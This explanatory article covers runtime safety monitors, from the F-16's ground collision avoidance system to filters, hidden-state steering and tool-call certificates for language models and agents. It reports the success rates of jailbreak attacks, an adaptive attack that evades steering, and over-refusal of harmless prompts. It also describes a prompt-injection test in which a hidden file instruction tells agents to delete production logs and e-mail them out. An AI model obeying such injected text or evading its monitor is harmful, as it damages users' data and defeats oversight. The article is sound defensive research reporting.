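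Auto GCAS also checks its own inputs. If the navigation unit failed and reported the wrong attitude for the aircraft, the recovery could roll the jet upside down and pull it into the ground. Hardware and software tests look for such faults, and Auto GCAS does not activate when a subsystem it needs has failed. Hobbs and colleagues recommend that monitors in general check for missing "heartbeat" signals from components and for measurements outside a reasonable range.

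A monitor that stands down after a sensor fault suits an aircraft with a pilot, who can usually fly without the system. It would be wrong for a neural network with no human backup, because it would leave the untrusted network in control of the plant. The designer therefore needs a fallback that works without the failed sensor. An off switch for the monitor creates the same problem, and the untrusted controller must have no access to it.

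### The 1.5-second criterion

To limit false alarms, the developers had to define when a recovery counts as one. They decided that a recovery is not a false alarm if it starts after an alert pilot would already have pulled up. This test does not require guessing the pilot's intentions.

In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground at many dive angles, bank angles and speeds, and started an aggressive recovery when they reached the limit of their comfort. After each run they rated the timing, their anxiety and the force of the manoeuvre. The study expressed the results as the time available, meaning how much longer the pilot could have waited before a recovery would just scrape the ground. The developers chose 1.5 seconds as the criterion, so a recovery that begins with less time available does not count as a nuisance.

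Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015) call this interval the nuisance budget in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*. They found that the timing could be the same for all aircraft because the recovery path already accounts for how sharply each type can turn.

Earlier systems triggered at a set height, which Air & Space Forces Magazine points out may be too late in a fast, steep dive. An aircraft sinking at 9,400 feet per minute loses 235 feet in 1.5 seconds, and one sinking at 38,500 feet per minute loses about 960. A single height margin would trigger either needlessly early for the first aircraft or too late for the second.

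The budget also limits the safety margins. The buffers for map errors, navigation errors and delay all make the system act earlier, so together they have to fit into 1.5 seconds. The car's monitor also has margins, for the control period, delay, sensor errors and weak brakes, and with these it switches at a gap of 58.7 metres at 20 m/s. If the brakes and sensors are in fact perfect, the car could have continued at that speed for another 0.93 seconds before it had to brake. This rises to 1.17 seconds at 30 m/s and 1.42 seconds at 40 m/s. If drivers tolerated the same 1.5 seconds as the pilots, which would need testing, these margins would become a nuisance at speeds slightly above 40 m/s. Better knowledge of the brakes would then reduce false alarms as well as stopping distances.

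### What made test pilots trust it

Lyons and colleagues interviewed 15 test pilots who knew the system well and found that they trusted it mainly because it could avoid false alarms. In an earlier psychological study reported by Hobbs and colleagues, one pilot expected that a single false pull-up would make pilots turn the system off.

The interviewed pilots also valued the two arrows on the head-up display, which move towards each other as a recovery approaches and meet when it is due, so the takeover does not surprise them. They liked the familiar manoeuvre and had seen the system work in tests. However, they were a small group of specialists, and the interviews do not show how often ordinary squadron pilots leave the system on.

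Pilots can also trust the system too much. Lyons and colleagues warn that a pilot who believes the system will always help may fly more aggressively, and that the arrows could make this easier by showing exactly how close the limit is. The system's design assumes that pilots fly as they did before they had it. If they start to use the last 1.5 seconds as a normal part of flying, dangerous situations become more frequent and the same 2% miss rate leads to more deaths. The Air Force Research Laboratory reports that a test director for the F-35's version also warned against over-reliance.

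### Counting saves and failures

In August 2026, Lockheed Martin credited Auto GCAS with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s since late 2014. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* lists 12 pilots and 11 aircraft. The laboratory had counted 11 pilots and 10 aircraft after a rescue in July 2020, so the two totals probably differ because the pages were last updated at different times.

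The Air Force Safety Center and Lockheed Martin disagree about how many F-22s the software has saved. Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska* describes three incidents, in 2016, 2020 and 2021. The Safety Center counts all three as saves, while Lockheed Martin counts only the one in 2020. In that case a disoriented pilot had rolled past the vertical, and the software pulled the jet out of a dive at about 600 mph. In 2016 the software only sounded an alert, and the pilot recovered by himself from 1,540 feet above the sea. The F-22's system simply enforces a minimum altitude that the pilot sets. An aircraft can go below that altitude without being about to crash, which makes it harder to tell whether an activation saved anyone.

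None of these counts includes misses or false pull-ups, so they do not give a success rate. The often-quoted 98% is a design figure, which Lyons and colleagues describe as the share of past accidents that the system should be able to prevent. Twelve rescues are too few to confirm it, because even if the system had missed nothing in that time, they would show with 95% confidence only that it catches at least 78% of dangers. Showing 98% with the same confidence would take 149 rescues without a miss.

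In April 2018, a pilot of the Thunderbirds display team lost consciousness in an F-16 and died when it crashed. The U.S. Air Force's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* attributes the accident to the loss of consciousness, and its account of the flight and the aircraft's systems does not mention Auto GCAS, so the crash is not evidence that Auto GCAS missed a danger. The accident does show how little time such a system may have to act. The pilot stopped controlling the aircraft about 3,500 feet above the ground, and recovery from that dive was impossible below 2,300 feet. At its rate of descent, the aircraft took less than two seconds to fall from the first height to the second. The pilot began to pull back on the stick again only about a second before impact.

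According to Air Combat Command, the system worked by the early 1990s, but the Air Force halted the programme because of data on disoriented pilots flying into terrain. Colonel Pete Mapes, a pilot and physician, reviewed the decision in 2003 and found that the study behind it had no denominators, the totals needed to turn accident counts into rates. Two years earlier, Major Aaron George and the photographer Judson Brohmer had died in a jet without the system. A squadron commander quoted by Air Force Reserve Command believes that an automatic pull-up could have saved them.

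### Monitors that protect the mission

A monitor can keep a vehicle safe while the vehicle fails at its task. For example, a monitor that checks only for collisions would not intervene if a delivery van skipped its stops. In *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, Tsai and Hariri (2026) therefore add completing the task to the monitor's conditions. A mission consists of checkpoints the car must pass, a goal, zones it must not enter and limited fuel. Before the car carries out a command, the monitor predicts the next few steps. It rejects the command if any predicted state is too close to a collision or the road's edge, or if the car could no longer complete the mission from there.

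They tested this in a driving simulator by inserting faults into the planner's commands, with 108 runs per monitor:

| Monitor | Missions completed | Mission faults detected | Fallback activations per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 0% | 0 |
| Mission rules, present state only | 44% | 41% | 30.3 |
| Vehicle safety only, with prediction | 48% | 0% | 2.8 |
| Simplex, vehicle safety only | 44% | 0% | 1.4 |
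| Vehicle and mission, with prediction | 73% | 59% | 5.4 |

The vehicle-only monitors score zero because they are designed without information about checkpoints or fuel. The monitor in the second row detected 41% of the faults and activated the fallback about 30 times per run, but the car completed no more missions than without it. A mission often can't be saved once one of its rules is visibly broken, so even a high detection rate helps little if the monitor detects faults only at that point.

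The new monitor also helped when a neural network trained for motorway driving issued the commands instead of the rule-based planner. In 36 runs, it raised the share of completed missions from 28% to 75%.

False alarms are less well covered. Tsai and Hariri measured them in runs without faults and found that the monitor rejected between 1% and 11% of acceptable commands, depending on how far it looked ahead. They recommend predicting four steps ahead. With eight steps, however, the system completed as many missions with faults, rejected 2% of acceptable commands instead of 8%, and completed every mission without faults instead of 83%. The averages for completed missions and fallback activations in the runs without faults are all multiples of one sixth, which suggests only six runs per setting, too few to show clearly which setting is better.

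The fallback is the larger weakness. It had activated in all 30 failed missions that Tsai and Hariri analysed, and the vehicle breached its own safety limits in 24 of them. This fallback follows the lane and slows down, and nobody has proved that it keeps the car safe. The monitor also predicts only what happens under the proposed command. It does not check that the fallback could take over afterwards, a condition that the safety theorem depends on. Adding the mission to a monitor does not replace that check. When safety and the mission conflict, the designer also has to decide which takes priority, since slowing down for safety can use up the time or fuel that the mission needs.

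### What certification asks

ASTM F3269 is the aviation industry's standard practice for monitors of this kind. It treats run-time assurance as an alternative to proving a complex function safe at design time. Such a system needs a safety monitor, a switch and one or more recovery functions, among other parts. The developer has to assure these parts to the level the hazard requires, but does not have to assure the function they supervise.

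For passenger aircraft, catastrophic failures must be rarer than one in a billion flight hours. If the untrusted controller causes one danger per 100,000 hours, as in the earlier illustration, a monitor that catches 98% of them leaves one accident in five million hours, which is 200 times the limit. To meet the limit, the monitor could miss no more than one danger in 10,000. To show this by testing alone, with 95% confidence, engineers would need about 30,000 recoveries without a failure. Hobbs and colleagues see monitors as a near-term path to certifying autonomous controllers, but at this level certification would depend on proofs about the fallback and the switching condition, or on a controller that rarely causes danger.

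Aviation authorities already certify automatic takeover from human pilots. In February 2026 the HondaJet Elite II became the first twin-engine jet approved by the US Federal Aviation Administration for Garmin's Emergency Autoland, which lands an aircraft without the pilot's help. AIN's *Emergency Autoland Reshapes Light Aircraft Market* (2026) also describes the first use of Garmin's emergency systems in a real emergency. When the cabin of a twin turboprop lost pressure, the systems took over automatically and landed the plane near Denver. The two pilots had put on oxygen masks and were conscious throughout, but they let the system finish the flight because of cloud, mountains and ice.

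## Applying the design to language models and software agents

A language model is a neural network that writes text one token at a time, and a token is a word or part of a word. An agent is a language model whose output also triggers actions in software, such as deleting a file or paying a bill. Nobody can prove either of them safe, so both fit the role of the untrusted controller. The other parts of the design are harder to fill:

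| Part | Car and wall | Text generator | Agent with software tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed input | acceleration | next token | tool call |
| State | gap and speed | text so far | facts about files, permissions or accounts |
| Rule | do not hit the wall | write nothing harmful | cause no serious damage |
| Barrier value | spare stopping distance | score from a classifier | predicted margin or risk |
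| Fallback | full braking | another token, or a refusal | halt, ask a person, or recover |

*Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) calls transferring the design to language models "non-trivial" because they fail through faulty probabilistic reasoning rather than hardware faults or explicit logic errors. That difference alone should not matter, since the safety theorem covers any input, whatever caused it. The transfer is difficult because no formula defines "harmful text" and no equation of motion predicts what a tool call will do.

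### Filtering text one token at a time

At each step a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and the software draws one of them. Miyaoka and Inoue (2024), in *CBF-LLM*, put a filter between these two operations. If x is the text so far and h(x) is its score, the filter allows token t only if

h(x + t) ≥ (1 − α)h(x),

where x + t is the text with the token added. This is the step-by-step version of the condition dh/dt ≥ −αh. With α = 1 the score only has to stay non-negative, and with α = 0 it may never fall. (The formula for the filter in the 2024 paper has the inequality reversed, but the algorithm has it right.)

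The filter goes through the tokens from most to least probable, scores the text that each would produce, and stops when 30 have met the condition. It sets the probabilities of all other tokens to zero and rescales those of the 30. The result is the closest distribution to the original that obeys the condition, so this is a correcting filter.

In the tests, Llama 3 had to write only positive text. The value of h was a small sentiment classifier's "positive" score minus the larger of its "neutral" and "negative" scores. Across 100 samples from one opening sentence, a plain blocklist (α = 1) rejected an average of 210 tokens per text, compared with 138 at α = 0.8 and 162 at α = 0.3. Miyaoka and Inoue concluded that the barrier condition needs fewer interventions than the blocklist.

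Their larger test, in Miyaoka and Inoue's *Control Barrier Function for Aligning Large Language Models* (2025), does not clearly support this. It used 50 openings, and another language model rated the results:

| α | Rejected tokens per text | Naturalness | Positiveness | Seconds per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0 | 0.375 | 0.242 | 0.114 |
| 1 (blocklist) | 368 | 0.358 | 0.368 | 0.141 |
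| 0.8 | 299 | 0.333 | 0.356 | 0.135 |
| 0.6 | 469 | 0.364 | 0.363 | 0.137 |
| 0.4 | 335 | 0.347 | 0.350 | 0.135 |
| 0.2 | 575 | 0.327 | 0.385 | 0.140 |
| 0 | about 10,500 | 0.324 | 0.660 | 0.548 |

The blocklist rejected fewer tokens than two of the intermediate settings and did about as well on both ratings. At α = 0, one text ended in a string of cheerful hashtags, which the classifier scored favorably.

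The result of adding a token to a text is known exactly, so the dynamics are not a problem here. If the text starts with h ≥ 0 and some token always passes the check, h never becomes negative. But nobody has proved that a token always passes, and the published algorithm has no exit condition for when fewer than 30 pass. A designer could borrow from Black-Box Simplex and accept a token only if the text could still end with a stored closing sentence that passes the check.

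The weak part is h, because the guarantee covers only the classifier's score. The independent rating of positiveness rose much less than a guarantee of positive text would suggest. The classifier was also trained on whole texts, but the filter applies it to fragments such as "It is a". A sentence may begin with criticism and end with praise, so Miyaoka and Inoue also tried checking only every third token. With two candidate continuations per step, this version produced no non-positive texts, while 30% of texts were non-positive under a method that just picks the better candidate.

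One argument for the filter is that it is an add-on that needs no retraining. Operators can add a second filter, such as one for readability, or switch off a faulty one and keep the service running. Being able to add filters is an advantage, but switching one off leaves the language model unmonitored.

### Steering hidden states

Scoring every candidate token with another model takes time. Tran, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *BarrierSteer*, instead apply the barrier to hidden states, the lists of numbers that a language model computes internally on the way to each token. Their method has four steps:

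1. Collect hidden states from safe and unsafe responses. Every token inherits the label of its whole response.
2. Train small networks to be non-negative on the safe states, with at least one of them negative on each unsafe state.
3. Combine these networks into one smooth function B that never exceeds the smallest of them.
4. While the model writes, check B at every token. If the barrier condition fails, make the smallest change to the hidden state that restores it.

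The training data came from 320 harmful behaviours and nine kinds of attack, and the test used 80 other behaviours. The researchers kept an adaptive attack, which tunes itself against the defended model, out of the training data. The table gives percentages without and with steering:

| Model | Success of the nine attacks | Success of the adaptive attack | Refusals of harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
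| Gemma-2-9B | 19.5 → 0.0 | 70 → 53 | 28.0 → 32.0 |
| Ministral-8B | 51.2 → 0.8 | 74 → 20 | 20.4 → 21.0 |
| Llama2-7B | 6.1 → 1.3 | 72 → 2 | 41.6 → 43.4 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 23.9 → 0.7 | 62 → 25 | 27.6 → 29.4 |

Steering took 2.4 milliseconds per corrected token, compared with 191 for the closest earlier method. Combining 14 separately trained barriers, one for each category of harm, reduced Qwen2-1.5B's share of harmful responses from 22.8% to 0.9%, while a single barrier reduced it to 4.7% on average.

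The defence worked well against familiar attacks, but the adaptive attack still succeeded against the defended Gemma about half the time, and its success rate varied widely between training runs. Steering also did not always preserve ability, as Qwen's score on a mathematics test fell from 25% to 13%. Three other steering methods had the same effect, so the cause may be the way all of them intervene. Stronger steering cut the adaptive attack's success rate on Qwen to under 3%, but the model then refused 77% of harmless prompts.

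The theorem behind the method guarantees much less than the method achieved in tests. It assumes that the filter can move the hidden state at will, and it does not model how the network computes the next state. Even under that assumption, the setting in the table (α = 0.01) only requires a violation to shrink by 1% per token, so the violation could take 69 tokens to halve. Tran and colleagues say that the guarantee depends on the learned barriers capturing the intended rule, and that it is not a worst-case guarantee for text. A solver can search a neural barrier function for errors when the plant's equations and the unsafe states are known, but nobody can give it a definition of harmful text to check against.

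Another line of work starts from a mathematical model of the network. *Stopping LLMs from Going Rogue* proves that, in a continuous-time model, control over the first token alone turns almost any suitable score into a barrier function. Singh, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation*, add a margin that the score must never enter. Their proof assumes the filter can change the first token by any amount. In 150 simulated runs with two tokens, the score never crossed the safety threshold, but it entered the margin in 1.3% of runs. The researchers suspect the cause is the time between the filter's updates, which the proof ignores, and they make no claims about deployed language models.

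Software can delete generated text before anyone reads it, whereas a moving car can't undo its motion. *RBCBF* describes a method that treats a violation as risk that has built up along the text, goes back to an earlier token, and corrects the probabilities from there.

### Recovering instead of refusing

Most guardrails for language models block a bad output and stop. In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) point out that an agent steering a car towards an obstacle can cause an accident by refusing to act. Their guardrail, ReGuard, is a switching monitor with a learned fallback.

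The designer supplies a function ℓ that measures the distance to failure, such as the gap to an obstacle or the money left in a budget. The safety value of a state is the smallest ℓ that the plant will ever reach if the agent does its best to stay safe:

V = max over all policies of (min over all future times of ℓ).

For the car and the wall, ℓ is the gap d. Under full braking, the smallest future gap is d − v²/10, so V is the familiar barrier function. For an agent, nobody can work out V by hand. Pandya and colleagues used reinforcement learning on simulated outcomes to train a one-billion-parameter language model to estimate it. The model predicts the value that would follow each possible action. If the predicted value for the proposed action is not positive, the monitor replaces the action with one chosen to keep the value high.

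In the main test, a simulated vehicle had to steer around obstacles, and the guardrail received only a written description of the scene. The table shows how often each recovery policy reached the goal or failed when it drove the vehicle itself:

| Recovery policy | Reached the goal safely | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the exact state | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, untrained for the task | 39.5% | 59.4% |
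| GPT-4o, untrained for the task | 31.7% | 68.2% |

Both general models are more than a year old, so the gap may be smaller today.

For comparison, Pandya and colleagues trained an ordinary guardrail to predict whether the next action would itself cause a crash. Stopping the simulation at each alarm gave the lowest failure rate but did not increase the number of vehicles that arrived. Adding a good recovery policy hardly helped, because the alarms came too late for any recovery. They came late because the monitor tested whether an action would leave the constraint set, when it should have tested whether the action would leave the safe set.

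ReGuard classified as unsafe only 56% of the actions after which its recovery failed. The safety theorem requires a monitor to classify all such actions as unsafe, so it does not apply to ReGuard.

The other two tests are less informative. A shopping agent had to get a basket under $50 by removing at most five items. ReGuard and GPT-4o each succeeded from seven of eight starting baskets, and the untrained small model succeeded from five. In the third test, ReGuard advised a driver played by another language model. It raised safe arrivals from 45% to 64%, or from 26% to 42% when the driver followed only urgent advice. The researchers gave ReGuard the correct steering direction, so this tested only its persuasiveness. The driver could also ignore the fallback, which breaks the assumption that the approved input reaches the actuators.

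Pandya and colleagues address the problem of unknown dynamics by learning from outcomes instead of from labels on text. This requires a simulator that predicts those outcomes reliably, and they acknowledge that many agent tasks lack one.

### Certifying tool calls from logs

*Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Baheri and Wei, 2026) uses agents' logs instead of a simulator. An engineer first reduces the state to a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the agent has permission to write. Software then estimates from the logs how often each tool call leads from one state to another, and gives each estimate an error margin. Where the logs contain too few examples, it assumes the worst possible outcome.

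The highest risk of harm within k further calls follows from the risk within k − 1:

V_k(s) = max over permitted calls, and over all probabilities p that fit the logs, of Σ p(s′)V_(k−1)(s′).

The sum runs over the possible next states s′, and V is 1 in every harmful state. The software removes permitted calls until the risk at the start is within a chosen limit. It never removes HALT, which hands control to a person and ends the task. With a chosen confidence, usually 95%, the limit then holds for every agent behind the filter, so operators can replace the language model without recalculating.

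Baheri and Wei tried this on a simulated file system. An agent could cause harm by changing permissions on production files without confirmation and then writing or deleting, or by deleting files elsewhere and then sending data out. The 4,000 logged tasks came from a careful agent that never did either. A method that took the logs at face value certified zero risk, and an adversarial agent then caused harm every time. The new filter forbade only 4% of the combinations of state and call, and no harm occurred.

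The same filter then supervised language models. In 39 of each model's 150 tasks, a file contained a hidden instruction to delete the production logs and e-mail them out.

| Model | Harmful tasks, no filter | Harmful tasks, with filter | Successful tasks, no filter | Successful tasks, with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 70.7% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 78.7% | 0% | 3.3% | 38.7% |
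| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.7% | 0% | 55.3% | 55.3% |

With the filter, no harm occurred across seven controllers and 1,050 tasks. The middle model also became more useful, because after the filter blocked its premature call, it tried again and requested the missing confirmation. *Soteria* (2026) uses the same kind of feedback with formally verified plans. If an agent skips a required check, the system blocks the call and returns the actions available at that point. If an approved tool runs but its result violates the plan's assumptions, the system aborts.

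This is the closest counterpart so far to a barrier guarantee for agents, but it depends on the engineer's list of facts. If the next state also depends on something the list omits, the risk can rise by up to Tη/2, where T is the number of calls and η measures the size of that dependence. With the ten calls allowed here, η would have to be at most 0.01 to keep this increase within the 5% budget. The test on the logs measured a difference of 0.08, which was within the noise, so the data could not rule out a dependence large enough to matter. The test did detect the omission when Baheri and Wei deliberately removed the fact about confirmation, but they stress that such a test can refute a list of facts and never certify it.

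### Irreversible actions and unsafe stops

A margin is enough for the car because h can fall only a few metres between decisions, but an agent can delete a database with a single call. No margin on the current state protects against that, so the monitor has to examine every call before it runs, and the agent must be unable to bypass the monitor.

The design can guard against actions that cannot be undone, just as it can guard against crashes, which are also irreversible. Baheri and Wei treat harm as a state that the system never leaves once it enters, and block the calls that could lead there. Knowing those calls in advance is difficult. The method's guarantee fails if the engineer's list of possible results omits one that can occur.

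They also assume that HALT is safe in every state that is not yet harmful. That holds for their file system, but an agent that halts halfway through moving patient records may leave a hospital with neither the old system nor the new one working. A software agent needs a backup set just as an aircraft does. One way to create it is to group calls so that either all or none take effect, which leaves the data usable wherever the agent stops. *Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (2025) suggests other conservative defaults for an agent that diagnoses faults in a safety-critical environment: only monitor, only reduce the equipment's output, or escalate to a person. Escalation works as a fallback only if the system can wait safely until the person answers.

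### The Safeguarded AI programme

A monitor could use a good mathematical model of the world to predict what an action leads to. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set out to make such models practical. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) proposed a "gatekeeper", an AI system that predicts the real-world consequences of an agent's actions and keeps the agent within agreed limits. AI models would help experts write a mathematical model of the relevant part of the world and specify the safety rules. Other AI models would search for a proof that the probability of breaking the rules stays below a limit, and a formally verified program would check the proof. Further training would turn the agent into a network that such proofs can cover.

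People would have to audit the world model, because everything else in the proposal depends on it. The gatekeeper also requires a proof about the agent itself, whereas a Simplex proof does not cover the untrusted controller. Dalrymple's answer to doubts about feasibility was to demonstrate the method in areas such as balancing electricity grids, where it could be worth billions of pounds.

The £59 million programme has since dropped its plan to develop specialised AI systems and cancelled the next funding round for cyber-physical applications, according to ARIA's page *Safeguarded AI*. ARIA says that AI advanced faster than it had projected, and that this disproved its hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. Since May 2026 the programme has focused on cybersecurity and on open-source tools that let many AI agents produce formally verified software and models. Eight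 projects share £22 million. Their aims range from containing AI agents to protecting code on Android devices. Dalrymple is now a technical adviser, and Nora Ammann directs the programme.

Proofs about software avoid part of the modelling problem, because a program's behaviour follows from its code. If the proof tools work, monitors and the isolation around them could take much less work to verify than the seL4 microkernel did. The proofs would not by themselves show how an agent's e-mail or payment affects the people who receive it.

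### Layers of simpler checks

In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) describe proposals for "Guaranteed Safe AI", which include Safeguarded AI, as speculative. Because testing cannot establish very low failure rates, engineers must also understand how a critical component works, which Bloomfield and Rushby consider infeasible for today's AI. They therefore think it better to expect the AI to fail and to surround it with guards that catch its errors. A guard may use AI if a simpler guard checks it, but the chain should end in conventional components that engineers can verify.

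Perception is the hardest part. A guard for a self-driving car has to recognise other vehicles, and a guard for an office agent may have to judge whether a message contains confidential data. Both probably need machine learning. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend diverse guards and narrow operating conditions to reduce the trust placed in it. Diversity helps only if the guards fail for different reasons. Two guards that each miss one danger in ten would together miss one in a hundred if their failures were independent, but still one in ten if the same wording got past both. Baheri and Wei's filter is a useful layer because it checks facts about permissions and directories, so a persuasive instruction hidden in a file does not affect it.

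*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) argues that no single layer can be enough for language-model agents, because nobody can list all their possible failures in advance. This is a good argument against relying on one text classifier, but a weaker one against a filter on a small set of tools, where engineers can list the harmful results even if they cannot list the reasons an agent might cause them.

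Some designs use only the separation between proposing an action and checking it. In *ADMITBench* (2026), a benchmark for industrial advice, a language model proposes an action, and an independent evaluator decides whether it is admissible and records the first check the action fails. According to its description, the benchmark does not inherit the formal guarantees of a verified monitor.

A layered design also needs a plan for errors that get through every layer. For new technology, Bloomfield and Rushby rely partly on resilience, which means accepting some failures, recovering from them and learning. They exclude irreversible harms and systems too important to fail. For these, they would use the same techniques only to detect near misses early enough for people to impose effective controls.
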